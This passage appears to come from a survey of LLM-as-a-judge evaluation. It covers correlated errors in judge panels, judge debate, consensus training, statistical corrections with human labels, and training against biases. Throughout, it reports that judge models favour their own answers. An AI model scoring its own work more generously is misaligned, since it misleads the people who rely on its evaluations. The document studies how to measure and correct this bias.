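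### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of judges helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose *K* judges have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging divides the variance of the error by

effective number of judges = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0, nine judges count as nine. With *r* = 1 they all make the same mistakes and count as one.

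| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine judges from seven model families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

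9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, according to Kohli's simulation. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On three other tasks, including the answer pairs in RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

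A panel is still useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's error rates imply that the average member was right on 67.5% of the main task, so voting was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking a judge at random.

Using judges from different developers did not stop them from making similar errors. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. Having judges reason before giving a verdict made their errors more alike (0.456). Weighting judges by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

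Some of the correlation between judges probably comes from ambiguous items, where judges might agree on a "wrong" label. But when Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Asking the same model several times is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, so five votes from one judge provide little more information than one.

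Averaging scores across a panel of judges dilutes self-preference but still favors the models on the panel. Suppose five models score one another and themselves, and each adds 0.5 points to its own answers. Each model's average rises by 0.1 points, so comparisons among the five are fair. A sixth model that isn't on the panel gets no bonus, so it looks 0.1 points worse relative to the five than it is.

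### Letting judges argue

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion can catch a biased verdict. A judge scores two answers, a critic challenges the scores, and the judge may revise them, for up to three rounds. The researchers made a change that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers or claiming that most people prefer one of them, and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same.

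In all nine pairings of judge and critic, the first round of debate made verdicts less consistent for every change tested. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on MT-Bench, it kept its verdict after a swap 71.5% of the time, down from 82.1% without debate. Two more rounds barely improved consistency.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but debate may just make verdicts more random. Their measure counts any change of verdict, and they encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. Running the debate twice on identical prompts would show how much of the inconsistency is noise.

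The effect of debate on a judge's consistency depends on the critic. GPT-4o-mini's consistency after the answers were swapped was 79.3% without debate and fell to 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself. It rose to 83.1% with a critic modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. But that critic was also a different model from GPT-4o-mini, so its unmodified version would be a better comparison.

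Ma and colleagues also had one model read several judges' verdicts and make the final decision. This was much safer than debate, with overall consistency typically within 2% of a single judge's.

Debate can appear to improve accuracy when one model is much stronger than the other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar after debating with GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so debate was no better than using the stronger judge. The software also counted unreadable first-round verdicts as "A" without logging them, which may have inflated the apparent gain.

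### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to correct judges without human labels. Their method starts from Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a model gains points for a win and loses points for a defeat:

new rating = old rating + step size × (result − expected result)

A small neural network adjusts the step size and the result for each comparison. It receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to give less weight to a win when the winning answer resembles the judge's. Training moves each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ratings.

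On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. The judges' ratings also became 63% less spread out, but the training rewards this, so only the human comparison is independent evidence.

A simpler option is to average the ten judges' original ratings. In the same comparison, this average had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than the corrected judges' average correlation.

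Agreement between judges can rise while accuracy falls. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another slightly more, but their correlation with people dropped to 0.510.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular when judges share a bias. Suppose seven of ten judges overrate a long-winded model by 100 points and the other three rate it correctly. The average is 70 points too high, so training pushes the three accurate judges towards the error. If all ten end up at the average, the total error is 10 × 70 = 700 points, the same as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the method, the total error can't increase. But it falls only if some judges err in opposite directions.

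### Correcting scores with human labels

A small set of human labels can correct a bias that all the judges share. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening, requires two figures: the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). It is the single-judge version of the equation that Jain and colleagues used, solved for the share of correct answers:

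corrected accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their example. Suppose people have labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and rejects 70 of the wrong ones. It then accepts 660 of 1,000 new answers:

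(0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60

About 60% of the new answers are therefore correct, rather than the 66% that the judge accepted. It accepted 540 of the 600 correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. With *θ* for the corrected accuracy, *p* for the share accepted, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> for sensitivity and specificity, *n* new answers, and *m*<sub>1</sub> correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong labelled answers,

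variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *θ*² *q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)²

Here the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The uncorrected interval is much narrower, 63% to 69%, but it does not contain the true value.

An interval of ±10 points is disappointing for 200 human labels. If people had simply labelled 200 random answers from the new model, they would have estimated its accuracy to within 7 points without any judge. A method called PPI++ starts from that human estimate and uses the judge to refine it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

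estimate = human average + *λ* × (judge's average on new answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

where *λ* controls how much the judge counts. Applied to the same example and to a better judge, the formulas give these approximate margins of error:

| Method, with 200 human labels | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±7 points | ±7 points |
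| Rogan–Gladen | ±10 points | ±5 points |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* | ±6 points | ±4 points |

Fiedler notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient. Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that its labels can be reused for other models, even if their accuracy differs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of correct answers in the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by less than one percentage point on average, while a method based on the judge's continuous scores was off by up to 14 points.

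Reusing labels is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, and self-preference violates that assumption. Suppose the judge in the example accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers but 50% of its own, and that it and another model each answer 60% of questions correctly.

| | Judge's own answers | Rival's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
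| Share accepted | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Corrected with the rival's error rates | 73% | 60% | 13 points |

The correction makes the favouritism look worse because it divides the 8-point gap by 0.6. Fiedler found a similar failure in real data from biology questions, where correcting two models' scores using the same error rates for both put the weaker model ahead with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each model and checking whether it differs between them. This check is necessary but can miss self-preference. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 for other models' answers, and accepts its own answers 10 points more often whether they are right or wrong. Its sensitivity for its own answers is then 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7, so *J* is 0.6 in both cases. Researchers should therefore compare the two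 error rates separately, which requires human labels for each model's answers.

### Training against known biases

Another approach is to train the judge to ignore features that shouldn't matter. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests for 12 biases, including length, false authority, position, gender and race. It adds a misleading feature to a pair of answers, for instance by giving the worse answer a confident tone. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the feature is added.

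This rate includes noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 10.2%, with 384 verdicts changing from right to wrong. But 291 changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 35.2%, and its accuracy fell by 22 points.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to this kind of bias. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both about 83% accurate before the changes, but their sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4%.

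Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on pairs containing the same 12 biases. They trained a control copy the same way on ordinary pairs.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Trained on ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
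| Trained on biased pairs | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 79.7% | 49.7% |

Based on the control, ordinary training accounts for 6.2 points of the 16.1-point drop in sensitivity, and the biased examples account for the other 9.9. The biased examples also lowered the JudgeBench score by 3.7 points and scores on three other benchmarks by less.

The trained judge may have overcorrected, though. A judge that ignored the misleading features should be about equally accurate on the original and altered pairs, but this one was 5.3 points more accurate on the altered pairs. The added style features in its training data always appeared in the worse answer, so it may have learned to treat a confident tone or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. The sensitivity rate can't detect such a reversal. A better test would also add the features to the better answer and check whether the judge starts rejecting it.

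Self-preference isn't one of the 12 biases. Training against it would be harder because the examples would have to come from the judge's own writing, which training may change.

### Removing self-judgments and hiding names

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to discard the scores that models give themselves. However, judges may still favor other models from their own family. Each model is also scored by a slightly different panel of judges, which can distort a ranking more than the self-preference did.

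In the MT-Bench table by Zhu and colleagues, for example, the last column shows the scores each model received after the social relations model's correction for empty cells.

| Model | All scores | Self-scores removed | Removed, then corrected for leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |

Removing the self-scores drops Gemini from first to third, but adjusting for each judge's leniency puts it first again. Gemini is the most lenient judge on the panel, so without self-scores it loses a generous score that the other models keep, while GPT, the strictest judge, loses a score from itself.

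Hiding authorship prevents a judge from responding to a name or to an "own work" label like the one in Chae and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't address a judge's preference for its own text. It may even strengthen that preference in some judges. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the real names, while small models favoured theirs more.

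### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Bias addressed | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show both orders and record disagreements as ties | Position | Removes the order effect by design. Small gains in agreement on MT-Bench | Twice the calls. Hides weak preferences and lowers accuracy where ties count as errors |
| Reason before the verdict | Style, in part | Less style bias in two judges. Large accuracy gain for Claude Sonnet 4 | May increase the preference for long answers and make judges' errors more alike |
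| Use a more accurate judge | Position and length | Strong correlation across eight judges from two families | Doesn't reliably reduce self-preference |
| Add judges to a panel | Quirks of individual judges, including self-preference | Nine judges worth about two in Kohli's tests | Higher cost. Shared biases remain, and models outside the panel lose out |
| Debate between judges | None reliably | Less consistent verdicts in all nine pairings | Extra calls, and possibly more random verdicts |
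| Train towards a consensus (UDA) | Disagreement between judges | Correlation with people rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but a plain average reached 0.89 | Spreads biases that most judges share |
| Correct with human labels | Overall over- or under-acceptance, even if all judges share it | Accurate when error rates are known and stable | Wide intervals. Can amplify self-preference if models share error rates |
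| Train on biased examples | The 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench | Sensitivity of 10.8%, against 20.7% for the control | Small losses on other benchmarks. May penalise harmless features |
| Score criteria separately | Self-preference | 31.5% average reduction in four highly biased judges | Some of the drop may be regression to the mean |
| Remove self-judgments | Self-preference | Removes self-scores by design | Family preference remains. Rankings need a correction for leniency |
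| Hide authorship | Reactions to names and labels | The "own" label raised scores for all ten judges in one experiment | Preferences for the text remain, and may grow in large models |
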